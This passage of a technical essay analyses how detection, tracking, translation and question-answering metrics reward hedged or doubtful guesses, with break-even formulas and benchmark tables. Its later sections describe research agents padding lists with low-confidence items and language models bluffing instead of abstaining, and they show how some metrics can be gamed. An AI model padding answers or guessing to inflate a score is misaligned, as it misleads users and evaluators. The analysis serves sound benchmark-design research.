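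If QueryInst still had a lower F1 than Mask R-CNN at these thresholds despite its higher AP, AP would be ranking the worse model higher for that use. If QueryInst's F1 at least matched Mask R-CNN's, its low published F1 would mainly reflect the missing threshold. The most direct test would compare SOLOv2 with a tuned threshold against the same network with Semantic NMS, at equal recall. Any difference in duplicates would show how much Semantic NMS adds to a filter that every user already has.

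## What each metric pays for a doubtful guess

A confidence threshold sets how doubtful a prediction can be and still be kept. When people choose the threshold that gives the best score, the metric determines that limit. Under average precision (AP), a guess ranked below all the others is worth keeping if it has any chance of being right. Under F1, panoptic quality and LRP error, it needs a higher chance, and how high depends on the model's current score. A guess that would worsen a good model's score can therefore improve a poor model's.

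### The break-even probability

Suppose a model has made n predictions for N objects, and TP of them are correct. Its developer can add one more, which has a probability p of matching an object the model hasn't found yet. The denominator of F1 is the number of predictions plus the number of objects:

F1 = 2TP / (n + N)

The extra prediction adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and 2p to the numerator on average. Expected F1 therefore rises if

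2(TP + p) / (n + N + 1) > 2TP / (n + N)

which simplifies to

p > TP / (n + N) = F1 / 2

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the matching result for thresholds. If a model's confidence scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so the break-even point never exceeds 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) gives the limit for other versions of the score. For F2, which weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, the limit is 0.2.

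Panoptic quality has the same denominator apart from a factor of two, but its numerator adds up the IoU of the matches. If a correct guess would have an expected IoU of q, the condition is

p × q > panoptic quality / 2

LRP is an error, so it is easier to work with 1 − LRP, which rises as the output improves. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the definition that Oksuz and colleagues give is equivalent to a credit of 2 × IoU − 1 for each match, divided by the total number of matches, false positives and misses. A correct guess turns a miss into a match, which adds credit and leaves the denominator unchanged. A wrong guess adds 1 to the denominator. With many objects, the guess pays if roughly

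p / (1 − p) > (1 − LRP) / credit for the match

When all the outlines are perfect, this gives the same break-even probability as F1.

### A strong model and a weak one

Suppose two models each make 1,000 predictions for 1,000 objects. The strong model gets 800 right and the weak one 300, and their matches have an average IoU of 0.8. The table shows how likely an extra guess must be to match an object for it to improve each score.

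| Metric and expected fit of the guess | Strong model: score | Strong model: p needed | Weak model: score | Weak model: p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Panoptic quality, IoU 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Panoptic quality, IoU 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| LRP error, IoU 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| LRP error, IoU 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

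Now suppose each model has another 100 boxes that its developers have not submitted, each with a 25% chance of matching a new object. Submitting them would lower the strong model's expected F1 from 0.80 to 0.79 but raise the weak model's from 0.30 to 0.31, even though users of either model would get about 25 more objects and 75 more false alarms.

This matters less for spatial hedging than for category hedging. A shifted copy of a box that has already matched has almost no chance of matching another object, so it worsens all three scores once it passes the threshold. The copy helps only if the original box has probably failed to match. Many shifted copies also have loose outlines, which LRP penalises most heavily of the three.

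Suppose a model gives an animal a 50% chance of being a sheep and a 50% chance of being a goat. Reporting both labels raises expected F1, although one of them must be wrong, because the break-even probability for F1 is below 50% for any model that makes mistakes. For the weak model, adding a second label with a 16% chance of being right would also raise expected F1.

Averaging F1 over classes makes guessing more attractive for the classes a model handles worst. If the model has found no objects of a class, its F1 for that class is zero, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it, just as under AP. The effect can be extreme in classification, where Lipton and colleagues prove that when a model cannot tell which examples have a label and gives them all the same probability, it gets the highest expected F1 by applying the label to every example.

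They illustrate the danger with medical articles labelled from a list of 26,853 subject headings. If a model loses the information it needs to recognise the rare headings, choosing thresholds to maximise class-averaged F1 makes it predict those headings often. A detector faces a milder version of this problem because it must place a box as well as choose a label.

### Free guesses under optimal LRP

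Optimal LRP has its own break-even point because the evaluator chooses the threshold after seeing the annotations. Suppose a class has four objects, and a model finds three with perfect outlines and makes no other predictions. Its LRP is 0.25. The developer then adds a guess at the bottom of the ranking, with a 10% chance of matching the fourth object perfectly.

If the guess is right, LRP falls to 0. If it is wrong, LRP at a threshold that includes it is 2/5, or 0.40. The expected value is therefore 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 without the guess. Optimal LRP is taken at the best threshold, which excludes a wrong guess, so LRP stays at 0.25 and the expected value is 0.225. Any guess with some chance of being right would improve the expected score. The same is true of F1 when an evaluator picks the best threshold on the test images.

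The advantage shrinks in longer lists. With the eight shifted copies, for example, a correct guess ranked below several wrong ones didn't change the minimum. The advantage matters more for rare classes, such as those in LVIS with only a few annotated objects. Choosing the threshold on separate images removes it, since the evaluator can no longer drop a prediction after seeing that it is wrong.

### How to get a perfect duplicate score

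The measures designed to detect hedging have a different weakness in that bad output can get an excellent score. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that an empty output gets a perfect duplicate confusion score. It also gets a perfect naming error score, because that measure counts wrong labels and gives no credit for right ones. Adding a labelled box can therefore never improve naming error.

A model can lower its duplicate confusion without withholding predictions. The metric is an average over predictions, so extra boxes that overlap nothing lower it even if they are all wrong. In the earlier example, three overlapping apple boxes contributed a total of 2.4, for an average of 0.8. Suppose they surround one apple and only one of them is correct.

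| Output | Duplicate confusion | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three overlapping boxes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The same, with 7 scattered boxes on leaves and sky | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, with 21 scattered boxes | 0.10 | 0.08 |

All the duplicates remain, but the measure has fallen by seven eighths. Standard suppression would delete only the middle box of the three, because the outer two overlap too little. Adding the seven scattered boxes would therefore lower the mask redundancy rate from *Falcon Perception-HD* from one third to one tenth. If the scattered boxes ranked last, AP would not change, so a comparison that reported only AP and duplicate confusion would favour the worse output.

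Naming error can be gamed in a similar way, because a wrong label doesn't count if its outline is too poor to match any object. Nobody appears to have exploited either weakness on purpose. Dividing the duplicate total by the number of objects instead of predictions would stop scattered boxes from lowering it, but an empty output would still get a perfect score of zero. These measures should therefore be reported with another that counts misses and other false positives.

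### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists met the same problem in 1884. That year, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

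Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Percentage correct penalises a missed tornado and a false alarm equally, so a warning improves the expected score only if a tornado is more likely than not. Just 28% of Finley's warnings came true, so on average each one lowered his score.

One of Gilbert's alternatives ignored the easy cases in which nobody forecast a tornado and none occurred:

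TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.23

This ratio equals 1 − LRP for a detector with perfect outlines and is the starting point for *SortedAP*. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would score zero. Gilbert was dissatisfied that the ratio also depends on how common the event is, so he proposed a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance.

Meteorologists now call Gilbert's ratio the threat score (TS). Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, list the probability at which a forecaster should switch from "no" to "yes" under several scores. This threshold is 0.5 for percentage correct and TS / (1 + TS), or half of F1, for the threat score. At Finley's score, the latter is 0.19, so warnings with a 28% success rate were worth making. The threshold is zero for the hit rate (recall), and also for a guess at the bottom of an AP ranking.

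A score with fixed prices would at least treat every forecaster alike. If a miss costs a and a false alarm costs b, a guess lowers the expected total cost when

p > b / (a + b)

Lipton and colleagues contrast this kind of rule with F1 because the break-even point depends only on the two penalties, not on the model's other results. If the penalty for a missed tornado is four times that for a false alarm, the break-even point is 0.2. Finley's forecasts then incur 164 penalty units, against 204 for never issuing a warning. With equal penalties, his forecasts incur 95 units and never warning incurs 51.

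For detectors, this would remove the extra benefit a weak model gets from guessing. But someone would have to decide how much each type of error counts, which the PASCAL VOC organisers wanted to avoid.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Another solution is to let forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. Brier's score, proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower values are better.

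Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain. Forecasting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for forecasting 0% and 0.25 for forecasting 50%. No other forecast does better than the forecaster's real belief. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that a reasonable-looking score can easily fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, instead of its square, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 30% and 0.30 for forecasting 0%. The forecaster does best by moving every probability below one half to 0 and every probability above it to 1.

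Applying the Brier score to Finley's results shows how much information the yes-or-no format left out. The last row of the table replaces each forecast with the rate at which tornadoes followed forecasts of that kind.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts, read as 100% or 0% | 0.0339 |
| 0% every time | 0.0182 |
| 1.8% every time, the overall rate of tornadoes | 0.0179 |
| 28% when Finley forecast a tornado, 0.9% otherwise | 0.0153 |

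Finley's forecasts still do worse than constant ones when treated as certainties, but better when treated as probabilities. The comparison slightly favours Finley because the rates come from the same three months, but it separates the skill of the warnings from their overconfidence.

According to Wilson and Ebert, Murphy and Epstein defined hedging in 1967 as issuing a forecast that differs from one's own judgement. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters gain nothing by doing this. Jena and colleagues use the word differently. A detector that reports a second label with a confidence of 0.10, and is right about such labels 10% of the time, would not be hedging by the 1967 definition. Neither would DETR, because it reported its real confidence in the second-best class when it filled its empty slots.

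By this standard, AP is more at fault for ignoring how doubtful predictions are than for accepting doubtful ones. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.05 lowers AP as much as one with a confidence of 0.95 if they have the same rank. A proper rule would accept both predictions but penalise the confident one far more.

### Why boxes are harder than rain

Weather forecasters answer the same fixed list of questions, such as whether a tornado will strike a district in the next eight hours. But an object detector's output determines which boxes the evaluator judges. If the evaluator applied the Brier score to each box and added up the penalties, an empty output would get a perfect total. Averaging the penalties instead would reward a model for covering the sky with zero-confidence boxes, since each would be a correct forecast that nothing is there.

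Adding a penalty of 1 for every missed object solves part of the problem. If a possible object is real with probability p, leaving out its box has an expected penalty of p. Reporting the box with confidence p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is always lower. The developer therefore has a reason to submit the doubtful box and to report its confidence accurately.

This works only while the boxes are independent. If a model draws two boxes around one apple, each may have a 60% chance of fitting well enough. An evaluator that tries the more confident box first will match the other only if the first fails, so the right confidence for the other is below 60%. How far below depends on the matching rule and on how often both boxes fail together. The confidence scores also determine which box comes first, so changing one score can change the right confidence for the other.

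A complete forecast would give a probability to every possible set of objects in the image. A list of boxes with separate scores contains much less information. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 on neighbouring boxes could mean two apples, one of them doubtful, or two guesses at the same apple.

### Probability-based detection quality

Hall and colleagues proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ) to bring probabilities into the score. A detector gives each box a probability for every class and a normal distribution for the position of two opposite corners, which together give every pixel a probability of lying inside the box. The evaluator then calculates two qualities for each pair of prediction and object, both from 0 to 1:

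label quality = the probability given to the object's true class

spatial quality = how far the box gives high probability to the object's pixels and low probability to pixels outside the annotated box

The credit for the pair is the square root of their product. After finding the pairs with the highest total credit, the evaluator calculates

PDQ = total credit / (TP + FP + FN)

This has the same form as 1 − LRP, so a guess again raises the expected score when its odds of being a match exceed the current score divided by the credit for a match. Hall and colleagues' own experiment shows how far this differs from AP. They ran Faster R-CNN on COCO's validation images with two confidence thresholds.

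| Threshold | AP | PDQ | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 24,523 | 20,444 |
| 0.05 | 39.0 | 4.4 | 29,922 | 130,009 |

Fewer than 5% of the extra boxes matched an object, which was enough to raise AP. For PDQ at the higher threshold, a box of average quality needed about a 30% chance of matching to avoid lowering the score. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that developers have to filter out low-scoring boxes before they submit them. PDQ therefore still depends on a threshold, applied at an earlier step, although Hall and colleagues present it as a measure without thresholds or adjustable settings.

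*A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (Ammirato and Berg, 2019) describes the entry that came second in a 2019 competition scored by PDQ. On one validation scene, the entry's best threshold was 0.5, which gave a PDQ of 15.8. The published counts fit the break-even rule, under which about 21% of the boxes near that threshold must be right for including them to raise PDQ. Including the boxes between 0.5 and 0.6, of which 31% were right, raised PDQ by 0.2 points. Including those between 0.4 and 0.5, of which only 19% were right, lowered it by 0.2 points.

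Ammirato and Berg also found that PDQ was highest when they replaced every remaining confidence score with 1.0. Label quality counts only for matched boxes, and a false positive adds 1 to the denominator whatever its class probability. For a matched box with a spatial quality of 0.5, reporting an honest probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.55, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.71. They remark that replacing the scores this way seems contrary to the spirit of the metric.

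Category hedging also raised the metric. Ammirato and Berg restored some low-scoring boxes that overlapped one another, reasoning that the detector had probably found an object but that its class was uncertain. They knew that one of each pair was almost certainly wrong, but while the model was still missing objects, a match raised the metric more than a false positive lowered it. The gain was small, and they doubted that it justified the computing time.

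Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, cite the 1.0 scores as evidence that PDQ is not a proper scoring rule. They also test spatial quality on three predicted boxes with the same stated uncertainty. A box 15 pixels too small on each side scores 51.9% and one 14 pixels too large scores 50.0%, although two proper rules prefer the second. This is weaker evidence than the 1.0 scores, because proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. A score is improper only if a dishonest forecast has a better expected result than an honest one, and the competition entry's dishonest forecasts did.

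Harakeh and Waslander instead apply proper scoring rules to individual boxes. They use the Brier score and a logarithmic score for class labels, and two other proper rules for box positions. They first discard boxes below the threshold that gives the best F1. They then sort the rest by overlap into true positives, duplicates, badly placed boxes and false positives, and report the results for each group separately. The calculation leaves out missed objects. The method can test whether a detector's stated uncertainty is accurate for the boxes it keeps, but the number of doubtful guesses kept still depends on F1.

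## The same reversal in tracking and question answering

Other systems besides object detectors can submit doubtful guesses. A tracker can give one object several labels, a research agent can add extra names to a list, and a chatbot can answer a question it knows nothing about. If the scores for these tasks also reward such guesses, the problem is more general than average precision (AP).

### Goodhart's law

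Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, argued in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The best-known wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

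For benchmarks, the claim can be more exact. A score stands in for what users want. It can put two models in the wrong order if they differ in some behaviour that raises the score without helping users. Suppose each model has a quality q, which matters equally to the score and to users, and an amount h of such behaviour, for example hedging:

score = q + a × h

value to users = q − b × h

Here a is positive, and b is zero or more. Suppose model A hedges more than model B by an amount d, while B's quality is higher by g. Model A gets the higher score if g is less than a × d, and B is more useful if g is greater than −b × d. The ranking is therefore wrong whenever

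−b × d < g < a × d

If all models hedge equally, d is zero and the order is right, even though every score is too high. A large enough difference in quality also outweighs any hedging. Showing that a trick inflates a score therefore doesn't show that a leaderboard ranks models wrongly. Showing that requires comparing two real models that differ in the behaviour but are otherwise close, as in the scene-graph benchmark, where only some models could submit several masks for one person.

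### Copied tracks in video

The closest parallel to the detection problem comes from TAO, a video benchmark with more than 800 object classes. Its main score, track mAP, works like mean AP but matches an object's whole track through the video instead of single boxes.

In *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild*, Li, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) took a video in which their own tracker followed a deer but labelled it "goat". Without further training, they copied the existing tracks and gave the copies other labels, which the detector had predicted with low confidence.

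| Metric | Original tracks | With copied tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Track mAP | 0 | 62.9 |
| Federated HOTA | 4.2 | 68.7 |
| TETA | 47.6 | 13.8 |

This is category hedging with whole tracks. One of the copies has the right label, and the wrong ones barely lower the score because they rank low. TAO's rules reduce the penalty further. Annotators could not mark every object of 800 classes, so the evaluation ignores predictions of a class if the annotators did not record whether it appears in the video. Federated HOTA, a version of the tracking score HOTA, rose for similar reasons.

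Li and colleagues designed TETA (Track Every Thing Accuracy) to close this loophole. It is the average of three separate scores:

localisation = matched boxes / (matched boxes + surplus boxes + missed boxes)

association = how well the predicted tracks keep to one object, averaged over the matched boxes

classification = correct labels / (correct labels + wrongly assigned labels + missed labels), for each class

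TETA = (localisation + association + classification) / 3

Surplus boxes are hard to recognise when many real objects have no annotation. The evaluator groups each prediction with the annotated box it overlaps most, if their IoU reaches a set margin (0.5 for TAO). Only one prediction in each group can match the object, and the rest count as false positives whatever their labels. The evaluator ignores predictions outside every group, since they may show objects that the annotators skipped.

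Suppose a tracker follows one deer perfectly but calls it a goat. Localisation and association are both 1 and classification is 0, so TETA is 0.67. If the developer adds four copies of the track, one of them labelled "deer", localisation falls to 1/5. All five tracks have identical boxes, so the evaluator has about a one-in-five chance of matching the one with the right label, and expected classification rises to about 0.2. If association stays at 1, expected TETA falls to (0.2 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47.

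TETA still does not penalise some guesses. On a partly annotated benchmark, it ignores a box on empty grass, which lies outside every group, and a copy shifted far enough from its object. When Li and colleagues raised the margin from 0.5 to 0.9, the localisation precision of their tracker, TETer, rose from 75.3 to 90.5 although its output had not changed.

The copied tracks show that someone could cheat, in one video chosen for the purpose. Li and colleagues also examined AOA, which won the TAO challenge in 2020:

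| Tracker | Classification | Association | Localisation | TETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOA | 21.86 | 30.56 | 23.40 | 25.27 |
| DeepSORT | 12.09 | 17.52 | 48.35 | 25.98 |
| QDTrack | 12.11 | 27.36 | 50.53 | 30.00 |
| TETer | 13.16 | 35.02 | 51.58 | 33.25 |

AOA classifies objects far better than the other trackers, partly because its developers trained it on extra datasets, but its localisation score is less than half of theirs. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to excess false positives, which they say result from tuning for TAO's metric. The table is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks, because the paper gives no track mAP for the other trackers. TETA also ignores confidence, so removing AOA's low-confidence tracks might raise its localisation score considerably, as similar filtering did for detectors.

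A test on different videos is more convincing. Li and colleagues took one tracker optimised for TAO's metric and one optimised for TETA, and ran both on BDD100K, a driving dataset with complete annotations, using the seven classes it shares with TAO. The tracker optimised for TETA did better on IDF1, BDD100K's usual identity score, although it had scored lower on TAO's metric. The other tracker produced more overlapping false positives. But the comparison includes only two trackers, and one of them comes from the researchers who designed TETA.

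### Repeated words in machine translation

Machine translation researchers dealt with duplicates long before this. In *BLEU* (2002), Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed scoring a translation by the share of its words and short phrases that also occur in human translations of the same sentence. This is a form of precision, and repeated words can inflate it. In their example, a translation consists of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in the human translation "The cat is on the mat", so precision is 7/7.

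BLEU therefore limits the credit for each word to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in the sentence about the cat, so the score for single words falls to 2/7. This limit, which Papineni and colleagues call clipping, prevents repeated output from earning repeated credit, as does the PASCAL VOC rule that each object can match only once.

A score based on precision also rewards stopping early. The two-word translation "of the" can have perfect precision if both words occur together in a reference. BLEU multiplies the score by a penalty when the translation has fewer words (c) than the reference (r):

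brevity penalty = exp(1 − r/c)

For a two-word translation of a 16-word sentence, this is e⁻⁷, or less than 0.001.

Papineni and colleagues considered recall as an alternative way to catch short translations, and explained why it would fail. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", a program that writes "I always invariably perpetually do" includes more of their words than one that writes "I always do", but its translation is plainly worse. The longer version resembles category hedging, since it offers three words where one is needed.

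Clipping alone doesn't catch this, because each of the five words occurs in a reference, but comparing two-word sequences does. Only two of the sentence's four sequences, "I always" and "perpetually do", occur in any reference, while both sequences in "I always do" occur in one.

BLEU illustrates how a metric can reward degenerate output, but it is not evidence of reversed rankings, because its designers removed these loopholes before anyone could use them to climb a leaderboard. It also shows that the trick that raises a score depends on which error the score fails to penalise. Precision alone rewards repetition and short answers, recall alone rewards padding, and AP rewards extra predictions at the bottom of the list.

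### Padded lists from research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches the web in many steps and then writes an answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 questions from 17 fields, many of which ask for a complete list. One asks which US states had a traffic fatality rate below a given level for at least two consecutive years. An agent has to find every item, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop searching.

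Another language model compares the agent's list with the reference answers, ignoring order. The main score is F1, calculated for each question and then averaged. Gupta and colleagues also sort answers into four types: fully correct, partly correct, fully incorrect, and correct with extraneous answers, which means the list contains every correct item and at least one wrong one. They call this last type the hedging failure, and describe agents that return many low-confidence answers to raise recall.

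The first four columns of figures below are theirs, in per cent. The last column divides the padded answers by all answers that contained every correct item.

| System | F1 | Fully correct | Complete but padded | Fully incorrect | Padded share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.90 | 66.09 | 10.30 | 9.95 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 78.98 | 65.18 | 8.12 | 14.13 | 11 |
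| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.86 | 56.56 | 9.89 | 12.78 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 73.24 | 59.41 | 6.56 | 19.91 | 10 |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.45 | 44.24 | 11.74 | 20.09 | 21 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 22.24 | 12.78 | 1.89 | 71.00 | 13 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku seems to pad its answers least only because it rarely found every correct item. When it did, it added wrong items about as often as the leading agent.

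These rates are a rough measure of hedging. They leave out padded lists that also miss an item, which count as partly correct, and they include ordinary mistakes. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists Pluto among the planets, which could be a mistake as easily as a hedge.

Gupta and colleagues write that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that output many guesses. However, a guess lowers the expected F1 only if its chance of being right is below the break-even point described earlier. An agent that has named seven of the eight planets, with no errors, has an F1 of 0.93, and a further name raises its expected score if the name has more than a 47% chance of being right. For an agent that has named only two, with no errors, F1 is 0.40 and the threshold is 20%.

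An agent that has found nothing risks nothing by guessing. If ten states meet the condition in the traffic question, an agent that simply lists all 50 gets

F1 = 2 × 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.33

An agent that admits it could not find the data gets zero.

Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 3.6 points on F1 but trails it by 2.9 on fully correct answers. This resembles the reversals in detection, though the models' margins of error for fully correct answers, about ±3.2 points each, overlap. Padding explains only part of the reversal. Gemini 3 Pro also gave more partly correct answers (about 21% against 14%) and fewer with nothing right, so someone who can use an incomplete list may reasonably prefer it.

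F1 has remained the usual score. Anthropic reported only mean F1 for this benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and *FALCA* (2026), an October paper on training search agents, also reports F1. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 95.0 in July 2026, far above the best result in January. But F1 alone doesn't show how many of the lists a user could rely on. Average F1 would be 0.95 if every list had all ten correct items and one wrong one, so that no list was fully correct, but also if 95% of the lists were perfect and the rest scored zero.

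OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard is stricter and counts an answer only if it includes every expected item and nothing else. Its best result in August 2026 was 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. OpenRouter gives models only excerpts from search results, while other evaluations let them open whole pages, so the gap between this result and 95.0 does not measure padding.

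The strict rule makes padding less attractive. If an agent is sure of the rest of its list, adding a doubtful item raises its expected score only when the item is more likely right than wrong, no matter how weak the agent is. But an answer with nine of ten items scores the same as an empty one. OpenRouter acknowledges that this makes small differences between search engines noisy.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

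A factual question usually has one answer, so it is obvious when a model pads its reply with extra answers. The model can still guess when it doesn't know. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rewards bluffing. Their proof starts from the fact that an abstention always scores zero. Some answer must be correct, so at least one possible answer has a chance above zero of scoring a point. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, some guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The break-even probability of being correct is zero, as it is for a box at the bottom of an AP ranking.

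*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, a test of programming.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Net score here is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Net score |
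|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 50 |

Model A leads on accuracy, and B leads by 30 points if each error costs a point. The order doesn't depend on choosing such a heavy penalty. If an error costs c points, B leads when

55 − 5c > 60 − 40c

which is true for any c above 1/7. Model B could also catch up on accuracy without learning anything. If it guessed at the 40 questions it left unanswered and got five right, it would tie with A, and its users would get 35 more wrong answers.

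Training can produce a similar contrast within one model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a reward for expressing uncertainty as well as for being correct. On GPQA, the trained model declined 27.5% of the questions and was 60.9% accurate on the rest, compared with 49.4% accuracy before training. Those rates imply that it answered about 44% of all questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, for a net score of about 16. The original model rarely abstained, so it answered about 49% correctly and had a net score near −1. A leaderboard based on accuracy over all questions would have ranked the original higher.

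The reward in this experiment also has a degenerate solution. It gave one point for admitting uncertainty, the same as for a correct answer, so a model that always admitted uncertainty would have received full marks. The trained model didn't always abstain, but it did on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that a moderate one could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

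### A leaderboard where the order changes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public test that counts errors against a model. Models answer 6,000 questions from memory on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The main score is the net score in the table above, on a scale from −100 to 100.

When the test came out in November 2025, different models led on its two scores. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's models led on the net score because they gave fewer wrong answers, the same difference in behaviour as in the example. Even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong.

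Anthropic reports a smaller reversal in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher, but its net score was slightly lower, at 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference in net score is within the margin of error.

As of December 2026, the same model now leads on both accuracy and net score. Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. As the inequality for g predicts, a few more or fewer guesses no longer decide the ranking once a model knows far more than its rivals.

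Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not correct

For Fable 5.2, the hallucination rate would be about 12/21, or 57%. The lowest rate on the leaderboard is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, just as an empty output gets a perfect duplicate score. The hallucination rate is therefore no better than accuracy as a headline score.

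Combining the two doesn't entirely solve the problem. According to Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who tracks the company's scores, its overall Intelligence Index in November 2026 gave a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate. This would strongly favour model B in the example, with 9.9 points out of 15 against 6.0 for model A. But consider a model with Fable 5.2's approximate results, and suppose it then answers one more question correctly instead of abstaining:

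| Right | Wrong | Not answered | Points for accuracy | Points for not hallucinating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 9 | 7.90 | 2.14 | 10.04 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

The total falls although the model has given one more right answer and no more wrong ones, because the same 12 errors now make up a larger share of a smaller group. Net score doesn't have this flaw, since a right answer always adds a point. But it always deducts one point for each error, so a model gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be too cautious for a quiz, and is surely not cautious enough for a question about a drug dose.

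### What a user can filter

A detector's user can raise the confidence threshold to remove doubtful boxes, but a research agent usually returns a plain list. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, an agent asked for the capital of Australia replies "Canberra or Sydney", and the reader can't tell from the reply which name to drop. The reader has to check every item, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

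Some agents do state how sure they are, but often not in a useful form. In a run that OpenRouter published, a model had to find the universities that appeared in three rankings. It named two of the five and added "Confidence: 55%". That figure applies to the whole answer, so a reader could not use it to remove one university and keep the other.

Padding does more harm in a written list than in a detector's output, because the user receives the whole list. But evaluators of research agents already score the finished list, so a wrong item usually lowers the score, whereas a wrong box at the bottom of an AP ranking doesn't.

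Agents could give a confidence for each item. Readers could then filter the list, and evaluators could use a proper scoring rule to test whether agents reported their confidences honestly. If evaluators instead ranked the items by confidence and calculated AP, agents would again gain by adding every name that had any chance of being right.
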